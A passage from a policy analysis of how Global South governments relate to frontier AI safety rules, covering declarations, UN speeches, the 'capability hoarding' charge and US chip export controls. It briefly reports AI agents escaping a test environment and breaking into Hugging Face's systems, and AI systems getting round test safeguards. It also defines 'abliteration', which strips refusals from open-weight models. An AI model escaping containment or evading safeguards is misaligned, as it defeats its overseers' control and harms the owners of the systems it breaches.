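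If a Western-led regime made whole countries remove Chinese equipment, as the Emirati company G42 did, or forbade them to run Chinese models, governments would have to pick a side, and they would probably follow their most important supplier. The Gulf would lean towards Washington, and countries like Laos and Pakistan towards Beijing. India would try to avoid the choice. Governments would not have to choose if the regime included both the United States and China.

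Developing countries can realistically threaten to block agreements in only a few forums. A determined group could delay the framework that Guterres wants within a year, because UN negotiators prefer consensus. It could not stop Washington and Beijing from agreeing on limits, or a group of chip producers from setting conditions on sales. Even at the UN, blocking a voluntary framework would gain these countries little, since they want many of the same things as its supporters, such as independent testing and help building their own capacity.

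The Group of 77 will probably agree to common tests and incident reporting, and insist on a paragraph about capacity-building but accept softer wording than it first demanded. A binding limit with inspections would put more strain on the group's unity. The group would probably start with a united demand for guaranteed access, but the countries whose cooperation the regime most needed would also receive the best private offers. If the Emirates and Malaysia settled early, the others' refusal would lose most of its force, and the regime's members would have less reason to offer them benefits for joining.

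## What Global South governments have signed and said on AI safety

Groups such as BRICS and the African Union have asked for both safety and access. Individual governments have left a more detailed record. Since 2023 they have had five main chances to endorse an international declaration on AI. Three came at summits at Bletchley Park in Britain, in Paris and in New Delhi. The other two came in autumn 2026, when European leaders launched texts specifically about frontier models. None of the five is legally binding or guarantees access.

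The table leaves out China, which has frontier developers. It includes a few countries that are not in the Group of 77, such as Türkiye, Kazakhstan and Mexico.

| Text | Main safety content | Wording on access | Global South signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Joint research on frontier risks; safety testing by developers | Welcome for policies that "could help" developing countries build AI capacity | 12 of 28 countries: Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Türkiye, the Emirates |
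| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Praise for earlier voluntary commitments; more work on transparency | Wider access to AI, to narrow digital divides | India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and others, among 58 countries |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Voluntary measures led by industry | Affordable AI resources, through voluntary schemes | About 45 of 90 countries, including India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and the Emirates |
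| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September 2026 | Mandatory testing before release; shared incident reports; a possible international institution | No widening of the gap in access to benefits; expertise and evaluation for all regions | 7 of 20 countries at launch: Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye, the Emirates |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Common evaluation framework; shutdown mechanisms; incident alerts | AI "widely available to all"; evaluation results that all regions can use | 2 of 9 countries: Bahrain, Sierra Leone |

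### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, governments agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that the companies developing them bear a "particularly strong responsibility". Signing therefore required little of countries such as Kenya and Rwanda beyond helping to study the risks. Britain chose whom to invite, so the list of 12 Global South signatories partly reflects its choices.

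In Seoul six months later, ministers from 27 countries agreed that a frontier model could pose severe risks if it gave meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons. The signatories listed in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* include every Global South government from Bletchley except Brazil, plus Mexico. China did not sign. Because Nigeria, India and Indonesia had accepted in writing by May 2024 that frontier AI could pose severe risks, it is hard to attribute their later complaints about safety rules to disbelief in the risk.

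The Paris summit of February 2025 moved the emphasis to access. In its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (copy at Digital Watch), signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits but added few safety commitments. China, India and the African Union Commission signed, while the United States and Britain refused, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025).

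Both signed in New Delhi a year later. The number of endorsers grew from the 88 reported in Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) to 92 on the list published by India’s Ministry of External Affairs (2026), made up of 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The declaration does not mention frontier models, loss of control or testing before release. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, in connection with both the resource-sharing plans and the security measures. The endorsers only "take note" of the main access plan, the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI.

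Around 45 Global South governments endorsed a declaration that focuses on access but does not guarantee it, so they will evidently sign some agreements without a guarantee. But they gave up nothing by signing. The American government, which is usually wary of commitments to share technology, could accept the text for the same reason.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The prime minister of Norway and the president of Finland launched the Call during the UN General Assembly's annual meeting of leaders. The text, published as the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), refers to recent cases of AI systems getting round test safeguards and gaining unauthorised access to real systems. The signatories make three requests:

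1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by experts with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

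The signatories also want all this done "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". A government could keep that promise without giving anyone a model, a processor or a grant, because the gap would stay as it is. The second request goes further, since trusted evaluations would benefit countries that buy their AI abroad, but no signatory committed to paying for them. Both passages are aims on the scale from aims to binding contracts.

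Seven of the 20 launch countries were from the Global South, and they signed on these terms. Presidents signed for Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa, and the prime minister signed for Singapore. Foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the Emirates, perhaps as a matter of protocol or to support the Call without committing the head of government.

Signing required very little of these governments. The most demanding request, mandatory testing, would apply to companies based almost entirely in the United States and China, and neither country signed. Kenya was in effect asking foreign companies to test products that Kenyans use. Donald Trump has dismissed concerns about AI as a "hoax", according to a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), so signing may have carried a small diplomatic risk. Bahrain and the Emirates signed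 even though they depend on American military protection.

The third request could become demanding for some signatories. An institution that verified compliance might need to inspect the Emirates' new AI campus, and it would need Singapore's help to trace chips passing through its port. Kenya would have much less to inspect. For now, though, the signatories have asked UN members only to "explore" such an institution, which governments could do for years without admitting inspectors.

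As of 22 September, the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not endorsed the Call (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). It remained open, and the number of countries backing it had risen to 32 by 20 November. Even if all 12 newcomers were from the Global South, the region's total would be 19, fewer than half the number that endorsed the New Delhi text.

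India's absence at launch is the most informative, because India doesn't avoid AI declarations. It had signed at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris, and hosted the New Delhi summit. One plausible explanation is that India subsidises companies that train their own models, which outside evaluators might one day examine too. Another is that it wants to lead on AI governance and may not want to sign somebody else's text. Neither explanation depends on access to American models. China had simpler reasons to stay away. Mandatory testing would apply to its companies at once, and it had just founded its own World AI Cooperation Organization.

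### Why more governments signed in New Delhi

About 45 Global South governments endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, seven signed the Call at launch, and two had signed the Paris Call by the day after its launch. The Declaration emphasised access and also required the least, so its higher total may reflect the promised benefits, the lack of obligations, or both.

The way each text was launched also matters. India invited governments to a large summit, where signing took little effort, and the support of both the United States and China meant that signing risked offending neither. Norway and Finland gathered their first signatures leader by leader. The difference between the texts is much smaller as a share of signatories. Global South countries made up half the New Delhi list, 43 per cent of the Bletchley list and 35 per cent of the Call's first signatories. The Bletchley text was mainly about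 safety, yet its Global South share was close to New Delhi's.

Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates endorsed both the New Delhi Declaration and the Call. Bahrain, South Africa and Türkiye signed the Call but are not on the New Delhi list. If access wording were the main attraction, these three should have preferred New Delhi. They may have had no senior official in New Delhi, and three countries are too few to support much of a conclusion, but they count against the idea that governments divide neatly into a safety camp and an access camp.

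The Paris Call drew the fewest Global South governments. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries, of which only Bahrain is from the Global South. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Türkiye, Kazakhstan and the Emirates had signed the Call seven weeks earlier but were on neither list.

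They may not have been present. But the Paris text also gives governments more to do. Its signatories commit to common evaluation methods, publication of non-sensitive test results, safety standards overseen by national authorities, and confidential channels for whistleblowers. A government would need new laws or new staff for most of this. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text is too weak, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). A promise may be too weak to restrain OpenAI and still burden a small ministry in Freetown.

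Two passages in the Paris text are directly relevant to countries that only use AI. In one, policymakers recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including "where harm crosses borders". If governments acted on that, Sierra Leone might be able to claim compensation for harm caused by a model built abroad, which would be a benefit of joining. In the other, developers acknowledge the danger of people removing safeguards from open-weight models, including by "abliteration", which means editing a model's parameters so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. They also want to preserve the benefits of open-weight models. The text does not settle which aim prevails if they conflict, which matters to countries that rely on free Chinese models.

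### What leaders said in September 2026

In 2026, 128 delegations raised AI at the UN, up from five four years earlier, according to Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the UN debate. Dunya News reported his figures. Jahangir and Hendrix collected a few sentences each from long speeches by leaders outside the main AI powers, so their collection is a better guide to what each government emphasised than to its whole policy.

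Nigeria objected most sharply to putting risk first. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," said Vice-President Kashim Shettima, delivering President Bola Tinubu's statement. He accepted that people could use AI to wage war, but stressed how it could improve health care, farming, education and productivity. The speech looks less like a rejection of safety rules given what else Nigeria has done. Nigeria signed at both Bletchley and Seoul, and Schwab and colleagues report that Nigeria and Kenya are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers among the 20 jurisdictions they studied. The government seems to want rules for foreign products sold in Nigeria while resisting any suggestion that Nigerians should use less AI.

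India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each country's right to develop its own models and decide how to use them. He also said AI would be part of India's partnerships with the Global South, which presents India as a supplier of the technology. A government with this view could accept common tests, but it would find a low training cap very hard to accept, and cheap access to someone else's model would not make up for it.

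Argentina's president, Javier Milei, opposed government control of AI innovation altogether, promising not to regulate in advance and to limit the liability of companies that use AI agents. Argentina is absent from both the New Delhi list and the Call's first list. Because its government objects to regulation itself, an access guarantee would probably not change its decision. A regime that needed Argentina, perhaps because developers had built large data centres there, would have to rely on trade pressure or wait for a change of government.

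Other leaders wanted more of the technology. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, asked for technology transfer, skills and affordable access, which is close to what developing countries were promised under TRIPS. DR Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, said the digital divide must not become "an intelligence divide" and backed the capacity-building fund that Guterres has proposed.

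Some of the same governments also wanted a say in the rules. DR Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries cannot be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" and should not simply receive standards they had little part in writing. Mia Mottley of Barbados said that AI will affect every state, so every state should have a chance to shape its rules. A regime could meet this demand at almost no financial cost by opening the drafting to more governments. But the states with frontier developers would lose some control over the text, which they may find harder to give up than money.

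Turkish president Recep Tayyip Erdoğan went furthest in supporting binding rules. The day after his foreign minister signed the Call, he urged countries to move faster towards a UN convention on AI, which would be a binding treaty and therefore much stronger than the Call. Türkiye has no frontier developer for such a treaty to restrain, so it can easily support one. South Africa took a similar position. It signed the Call three days before its foreign minister asked for an African role in writing the rules, and saw no need to obtain that role first.

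None of these leaders said that their country would refuse to cooperate on safety without guaranteed access. Pakistan came closest to setting a condition when it warned that slowing AI must not become a form of gatekeeping. But nobody was asking these governments to accept a burdensome duty, so their speeches, like the blocs' agreed texts, are good evidence of what they want but not of what they would insist on before cooperating.

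### The first Global Dialogue

Two months before those speeches, delegations from 163 countries, including more than 60 ministers, met in Geneva for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. No other meeting on AI rules has included so many developing countries. Brookings reports that the General Assembly had created the Dialogue the previous year and that the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired it.

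The meeting did not negotiate a text. Afterwards the two chairs wrote a summary, reproduced in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, of four areas where they saw views converging:

- AI can help development if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build "capacity, not access alone".
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so sustained investment is essential.
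- Governments must protect human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and children in particular.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to convene them.

The list does not include severe risks from frontier models. Guterres had given the meeting four priorities of his own, which IISD lists as safety, red lines (uses or capabilities that governments would prohibit outright), capacity and transparency. Of these, capacity features most clearly in the chairs' summary. The chairs may have left out red lines because delegations disagreed about them, or because few had a position yet. Either way, the 163 delegations gave no sign of a shared view on limits.

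The phrase "capacity, not access alone" also changes what would count as a benefit. A donor could satisfy a demand for access by paying for subscriptions to an American model, but the developing countries whose views shaped the phrase want people who can build, test and regulate AI, and computers to do it on. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) makes the same argument. It describes AI as "first and foremost a development issue" and warns that countries could come to depend on foreign systems trained on their own national data. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes these countries as choosing between closed American systems and open-weight Chinese ones, neither of which they fully control.

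The Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), from two networks of civil society groups, went further, calling for publicly owned computing power on a global scale and for "common but differentiated responsibilities". In environmental diplomacy, that phrase means that all countries share a problem, but those that did more to cause it and have more resources to act should do more. Applied to AI, the principle would limit American and Chinese developers first and leave other countries free to catch up for a time, much as the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. This could make a training cap acceptable to India. But foreign developers could avoid the cap by working in an exempt country, so the exemption would have to exclude them. The chairs' four areas of convergence do not include this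 principle.

The next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. By then governments should have a draft of the framework that Guterres requested, and they will have to respond to specific wording on tests and incident reports.

### From signature to law

So far, few governments have acted on declarations at home. Schwab and colleagues searched 20 jurisdictions for rules in four areas: assessing severe risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen had provisions in at least three areas, but only five had more than one provision in every area. As noted earlier, most of the provisions are not binding law.

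The rules also tend to apply to the wrong people for frontier safety. Prohibitions cover what a person or company does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so regulators would usually have to wait for someone to misuse a model before they could intervene. Almost all public bodies that evaluate models lack the power to act on what they find. An institute without that power could take part in shared testing, learn that a model gives useful advice on making a pathogen, and be able only to publish a report.

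The sample also includes rich countries, so these weaknesses are not limited to the Global South. The Call's launch signatories in the sample, apart from those in the EU, have asked companies to accept mandatory testing that the signatories' own laws do not yet require.

South Africa had even less in place at home, having withdrawn its draft national AI policy about five months before Cyril Ramaphosa signed the Call. His signature gives South African officials a presidential commitment to cite when they write the next draft. But other governments can learn very little from it about whether the country could run a reporting office or staff a testing centre, which is most of what a testing regime would need from South Africa.

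Participation is much narrower when a text is binding, as the Council of Europe's convention on AI shows. Eleven countries from outside the Council helped negotiate it, and Schwab and colleagues note that five were Latin American. None were from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the responsible committee only in 2025, after governments had adopted the text. The convention offers no technology in return for joining, but cost and missing incentives cannot be the whole explanation for the narrow participation, since most developing countries had no part in deciding the convention's contents.

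Kenya is the best early test of whether signing leads to further action. It signed at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and then signed the Call, all without an access guarantee. It is now drafting duties for companies that supply AI models. If those duties become law with a regulator able to enforce them, Kenya will have accepted a real burden for safety, which no declaration has yet required of it.

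## When safety rules are seen as capability hoarding

Kenya may be willing to accept a burden for the sake of safety, but other governments suspect that safety rules would hold them back and protect the countries already ahead in AI. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, made this case to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, this was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

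Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for licensing of frontier models. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that the American government rejected international controls.

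Dar said humans must be able to limit the speed and nature of AI's future capabilities, and he welcomed the recognition that nobody can win the current race safely, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026). But he warned that controlling the pace of frontier AI must not become gatekeeping. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports his reasoning that if a few set the pace while restrictions hold others back, existing divides will get worse, and a safety agenda could become "a strategy of technological exclusion". Dar added that because the risks fall on everyone, a handful of companies or capitals cannot decide how to manage them.

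Whether the warning holds depends on whom the restrictions bind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leading countries have 100 units of capability and gain 30 a year, while the rest have 40 and gain 20. With no rule, the gap grows from 60 to 90 in three years. If a rule stops only the leaders, the rest catch up in that time. If it stops only the rest, the gap widens to 150, which is the outcome Dar described. If it stops everyone, the gap stays at 60, which is smaller than with no rule, but the rest cannot close it.

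Pakistan has an interest in the argument, since it is a founding member of China's AI organisation and the complaint suits Beijing. But its position has been consistent. A year earlier its defence minister told the Council that AI must not become a "technological monopoly", according to Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter*. The Express Tribune's *AI must not deepen inequality* (2026) reports that Pakistan's IT minister asked for open-source models and fair access to AI infrastructure in November 2026. It also mentions a planned Pakistani data centre of 8.5 megawatts, less than 1 per cent of the planned Stargate cluster in Abu Dhabi. A cap on frontier training would not affect Pakistan for years, whereas limits on chips or open models would affect it at once.

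### The ladder

Development economists have long debated a similar charge. In *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002), Ha-Joon Chang argued that rich countries grew with the help of policies they now tell poor countries to avoid. The title comes from Friedrich List, a German economist who in 1841 accused Britain of using tariffs to climb to industrial dominance and then preaching free trade to everyone else. Chang showed that Britain's tariffs on manufactured imports were still around 50 per cent in 1820, and that the United States kept high tariffs for most of the period between its Civil War and the Second World War. The Netherlands abolished patents in 1869 and did not restore them until 1912.

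Britain also had something like export controls. From 1719 it punished people who recruited its skilled workers for jobs abroad, and later in the century it banned exports of textile machinery. It lifted these restrictions only in 1825 and 1842. They did not stop Samuel Slater, who left for America in 1789 having memorized the design of a spinning mill and had one running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790.

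The trade historian Douglas Irwin objected that Chang had studied only countries that succeeded. Many countries with high tariffs stayed poor, so tariffs may not be what made the others rich. Similarly, training a frontier model may not be what helps Bangladesh or Kenya develop. They are more likely to gain by using AI well, which would take affordable processors, models they can download and adapt, and people who know how to do it. On this view, a rule that stops anyone from training a stronger model takes much less from them than one that makes chips hard to buy.

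The analogy has two other weak points. An American cotton mill threatened Lancashire's trade but could not have harmed the rest of the world, whereas a badly controlled AI model might. Britain had also already industrialized by the time it recommended free trade. The AI leaders are still developing their capabilities, so a safety rule could hold them back too, depending on how governments write it.

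### Tiers, exemptions and licences

No safety treaty for frontier AI exists yet, so governments judge the intentions of the leading AI countries largely by American export controls. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies, none of them members of the Group of 77, could buy advanced chips almost freely, while countries under American arms embargoes, including China, could buy almost none. The remaining countries, roughly 120, were each limited to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s over three years. Small orders were exempt, and governments could raise their limit by agreeing to American security terms. This group included most of Africa and Latin America, but also Switzerland, Israel and Poland.

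The administration presented this as access in return for safety. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the aim as getting large chip clusters and the most advanced American models to buyers that accepted safety and security conditions. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement has the same structure, except that an international agency would certify countries, whereas Washington alone had drawn up these groups.

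The rule never took full effect. The Trump administration announced its withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters would have had to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, echoed the rule's critics, saying it had damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status", as Kharon reports.

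The US later eased the controls for China, their main target. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing licence applications for certain chips bound for China case by case instead of presuming denial, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* links this to Donald Trump's announcement that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200 if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. Export controls are hard to defend as a safety measure if the government will relax them for a payment.

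The current rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of BIS's performance measure, which is roughly 760 H100s, or about $24 million worth at 2025 prices. The rule also formally removed most of the 2025 tiers.

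Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences for advanced chips because the US commerce secretary judged that they carry a "higher-than-normal risk" of passing chips on, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Buyers in those countries with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore equip a site in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian company next door has to apply for one.

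The list responds to a real problem. Smugglers have moved large numbers of restricted chips through third countries, and American officials are examining whether some of the chips in $12 billion of deals between Nvidia and a Chinese company, Megaspeed, ended up in China. Washington can also punish an American parent company more easily than a local one. Still, Singapore had signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models only two months earlier. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) quotes the Singaporean government as saying it does not condone companies that use Singapore to get round other countries' laws.

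The charge of hoarding fits the rest of the Global South less well. Kenya and Nigeria are not on the list of five, and they are freer to buy chips now than they would have been under the 2025 tiers. The new rule restored licence requirements for an older group of countries that includes Pakistan and the Gulf states. For most African countries, lack of money and electricity is a bigger barrier than US licensing.

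### A model for selected organisations

Companies can also limit access. In April 2026 Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview, a model with a marked jump in hacking ability, to the public. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had similar tools. The eleven launch partners it named, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, were all based in the United States, and none were from the Global South. Anthropic also gave access to about 40 other organisations that it did not name.

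The selection had a logic, since Microsoft's and Apple's software runs in almost every country. When they fix a flaw, the update protects any hospital that installs it, whether in Lagos or Ohio. But nobody on the list had a reason to look for flaws in a Nigerian payment system or an Indonesian tax portal.

The restriction did not last long. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Two months is a short delay for a company that wants to use the technology, but it may be a long one for a government that has six people looking after all its computers and learns about the flaws at the same time as everyone else.

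### Where the computing power is

Even rules that treat every country alike would apply to a world where compute is very unequally distributed. A 2025 survey of AI supercomputers, led by Konstantin Pilz for the research group Epoch AI, found about 75 per cent of their computing power in the United States and 15 per cent in China, leaving 10 per cent for Europe, Japan, the Gulf, India and everyone else. These shares are approximate because the survey covered only a fraction of the world's machines. Oxford researchers found the same year that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI.

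Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but, by the usual industry estimate, less than 1 per cent of global data-centre capacity. Its share of AI chips is probably smaller, because much of that capacity serves ordinary banking and web traffic. The UN's regional economic commission estimated in 2025 that Latin America attracted 1.12 per cent of global AI investment while producing 6.6 per cent of world output. Investment is an imperfect proxy for compute, but it shows where the next data centres will be.

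These figures do not show that anyone is hoarding, because companies build where they find cheap power, capital and customers, and would have done so without export controls. But the gap explains why governments see a call for everyone to stop where they are as a proposal to make the present distribution permanent.

### Four questions for any rule

Motives are difficult to establish, and a rule can entrench the leaders even if its authors sincerely fear a catastrophe. It is easier to look at the rule itself and ask:

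- Does it bind those who lead?
- Does it leave safe uses open?
- Who sets the thresholds?
- Does it expire?

Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons does well on all four. It would apply to Americans as much as to anyone else, interfere with almost no legitimate work, and come from an agreement open to every state. It would not need to expire, because developing biological weapons will be no more acceptable in ten years. Limits on how capable a system may be, or on who may buy the hardware, are more difficult.

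| | Binds those who lead? | Leaves safe uses open? | Who sets the thresholds? | Does it expire? | Looks like hoarding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the strongest models | Yes, and them most of all | Yes if the cap is high | The United States and China, in the main proposal | Not by a fixed date | Little, if the cap is high and others have a say |
| American chip rule, November 2026 | Mostly not | With a licence | The American government | No | Largely |
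| Licensing of frontier models | Yes | Yes, but at a cost | Usually the regulators of countries with developers | Only if the threshold moves | Depends on the cost and the licensor |

A cap on the strongest models mainly restrains American and Chinese companies, since few others could reach it. A cap as low as the one Scher and colleagues propose would also restrict developers in Abu Dhabi, while one at 10²⁶ FLOP would leave almost every developer in the Global South unaffected. A cap on training also lets those in the lead keep whatever they have already built, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons. If OpenAI could go on using a model above the cap and an Indian company could never build one, India would have good reason to call this hoarding. To avoid this, negotiators would also have to limit the use of existing models above the cap, which those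 in the lead would find far harder to accept.

The American chip rule does badly because it restricts buyers abroad but exempts American-headquartered ones. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, and a Council on Foreign Relations fellow quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. Foreign governments had even less of a role. The administration issued the rule without prior consultation and is taking comments until 19 January 2027, two months after it took effect. The rule will remain until a later administration changes it.

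Chip controls could instead apply equally to all countries. The registry described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* would require chip owners in both Virginia and Johor to report their chips. Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities would also cover everyone. Malaysia might reasonably prefer these measures, even though both would be more intrusive than the American rule.

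Licensing, which Bengio proposed to the Council, is the least clear case. A developer would need a regulator's approval before training or releasing a model above some threshold. The leaders would have to apply first and most often, but the cost of applying does not rise in proportion to a company's size. Suppose safety tests, secure buildings and lawyers cost $20 million. A company spending $1 billion on a model would pay 2 per cent more, while one spending $50 million would pay 40 per cent more. The leaders might welcome such a rule, which is why critics of licensing accuse them of wanting protection from competitors. A regulator could charge small developers less or test their models free. A developer in Bengaluru would also want to know whether it could apply to a regulator in India or would need approval from Washington.

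In all these cases, deciding when limits should expire is difficult. Chips get cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers smaller and poorer developers every year. Negotiators could instead set the limit relative to the frontier, for example by covering only models less than two years behind the best. Restrictions on older capabilities would then end automatically, and the limit could not hold any country back forever. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen remains dangerous even when stronger models exist. A two-year limit makes sense only if defenders use the two years to fix software, screen orders for synthetic DNA or stock vaccines. A better clause might require a new decision every few years, so that those who want to keep a limit have to show that it is still needed.

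### Protection and consent

Defenders of strict limits can reasonably reply to Dar that poor states may be the most exposed to misuse of AI and the least able to protect themselves. In 2022 a criminal gang crippled Costa Rica's tax and customs systems, and the president declared a national emergency. Costa Rica was then a middle-income country, and the poorest countries have hardly any incident response teams. If someone used AI to make a pathogen, these countries would probably wait for vaccines as they did in 2021. A limit that keeps dangerous models away from criminals would protect Dhaka at least as much as New York, even if Bangladesh had no part in writing it.

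This argument is persuasive for misuse, where danger grows with the number of people who have a capable model, but less so for loss of control. Stanciuc reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models, where they took about 17,600 actions over five days. No limit on chip sales to Malaysia would have prevented that. Rules against losing control have to bind the companies at the frontier, and a government that faces only rules limiting the technology's spread can fairly ask why rules on loss of control are missing.

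Limits on the spread of AI models can also weaken defenders. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI-assisted attacks cause a small state 100 units of damage a year. Restricting the strongest models to a few companies might cut this to 60, because fewer criminals would have them. Letting everyone have them, including the state's own security team, might cut it only to 75. The best result, perhaps 45, comes from keeping the models from criminals while giving that team access. The state therefore has good reason to support a restriction but to object if its own security team is denied access.

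Dar's answer goes further, because a rule could make a state safer without that state having agreed to it. The political philosopher Philip Pettit calls it domination when one party can interfere with another at will, even if it means well or never interferes. The chip rules show this in practice. In less than two years, Washington put about 120 countries in a middle tier, took them out of it, made terms with Beijing and singled out five other countries. There may have been reasons for each change, but the affected countries could not have predicted or prevented any of the changes. Those who decide for others also tend to pay most attention to dangers they face themselves, so they might guard against an attack on American banks and pay less attention to one on mobile payments in East Africa.

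The argument from consent also counts against the critics. If a country refuses every limit and hosts unrestricted training, its neighbours bear a risk that they never accepted. Dar's own premise, that the risks of uncontrolled AI fall on everyone, gives every state a claim against reckless developers wherever they are. If every government had to agree before any limit took effect, a single refusal could block it, as happened to the TRIPS waiver for almost two years. Dar asked for inclusive forums with universal participation, which is a demand to take part in the decision. A state can do that through a vote on thresholds, an advance hearing and a right to appeal, without having a veto.

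Suspicion of hoarding raises F, the amount a government would give up to avoid unfair terms. The invented AI user, with an F of 20, refused a binding limit that was worth 15 to it. A vote on the threshold might lower its F to 10, and it would then join without a better promise of access. Better rules could therefore give governments some of what they seek through access guarantees, but would not satisfy Bangladesh or DR Congo, which want the technology itself.

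Resentment does not stop compliance where the penalty is large. On 18 November, a day before the chip rule took effect, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centre operators should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021 was at stake. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026) reports that the government planned to notify 117 approved projects. Two weeks later the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

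But a chip control needs more than compliance on paper. Johari also told parliament that Malaysia was struggling to enforce the rule because it did not know who was importing the chips, and asked Washington for the names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). If officials had consulted Kuala Lumpur before issuing the rule, they would probably have learned this in time to address it.

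## Which access guarantees could be offered

Fairer rules would still leave Bangladesh and DR Congo without the technology they are asking for. Members of a safety regime could offer them reserved computing power, cheap access to models, help adapting open-weight models, a capacity-building fund, a role in testing models and setting limits, or a share of AI revenue. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) groups such offers into inputs for building AI, access to finished systems, and money.

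### Six offers and their costs

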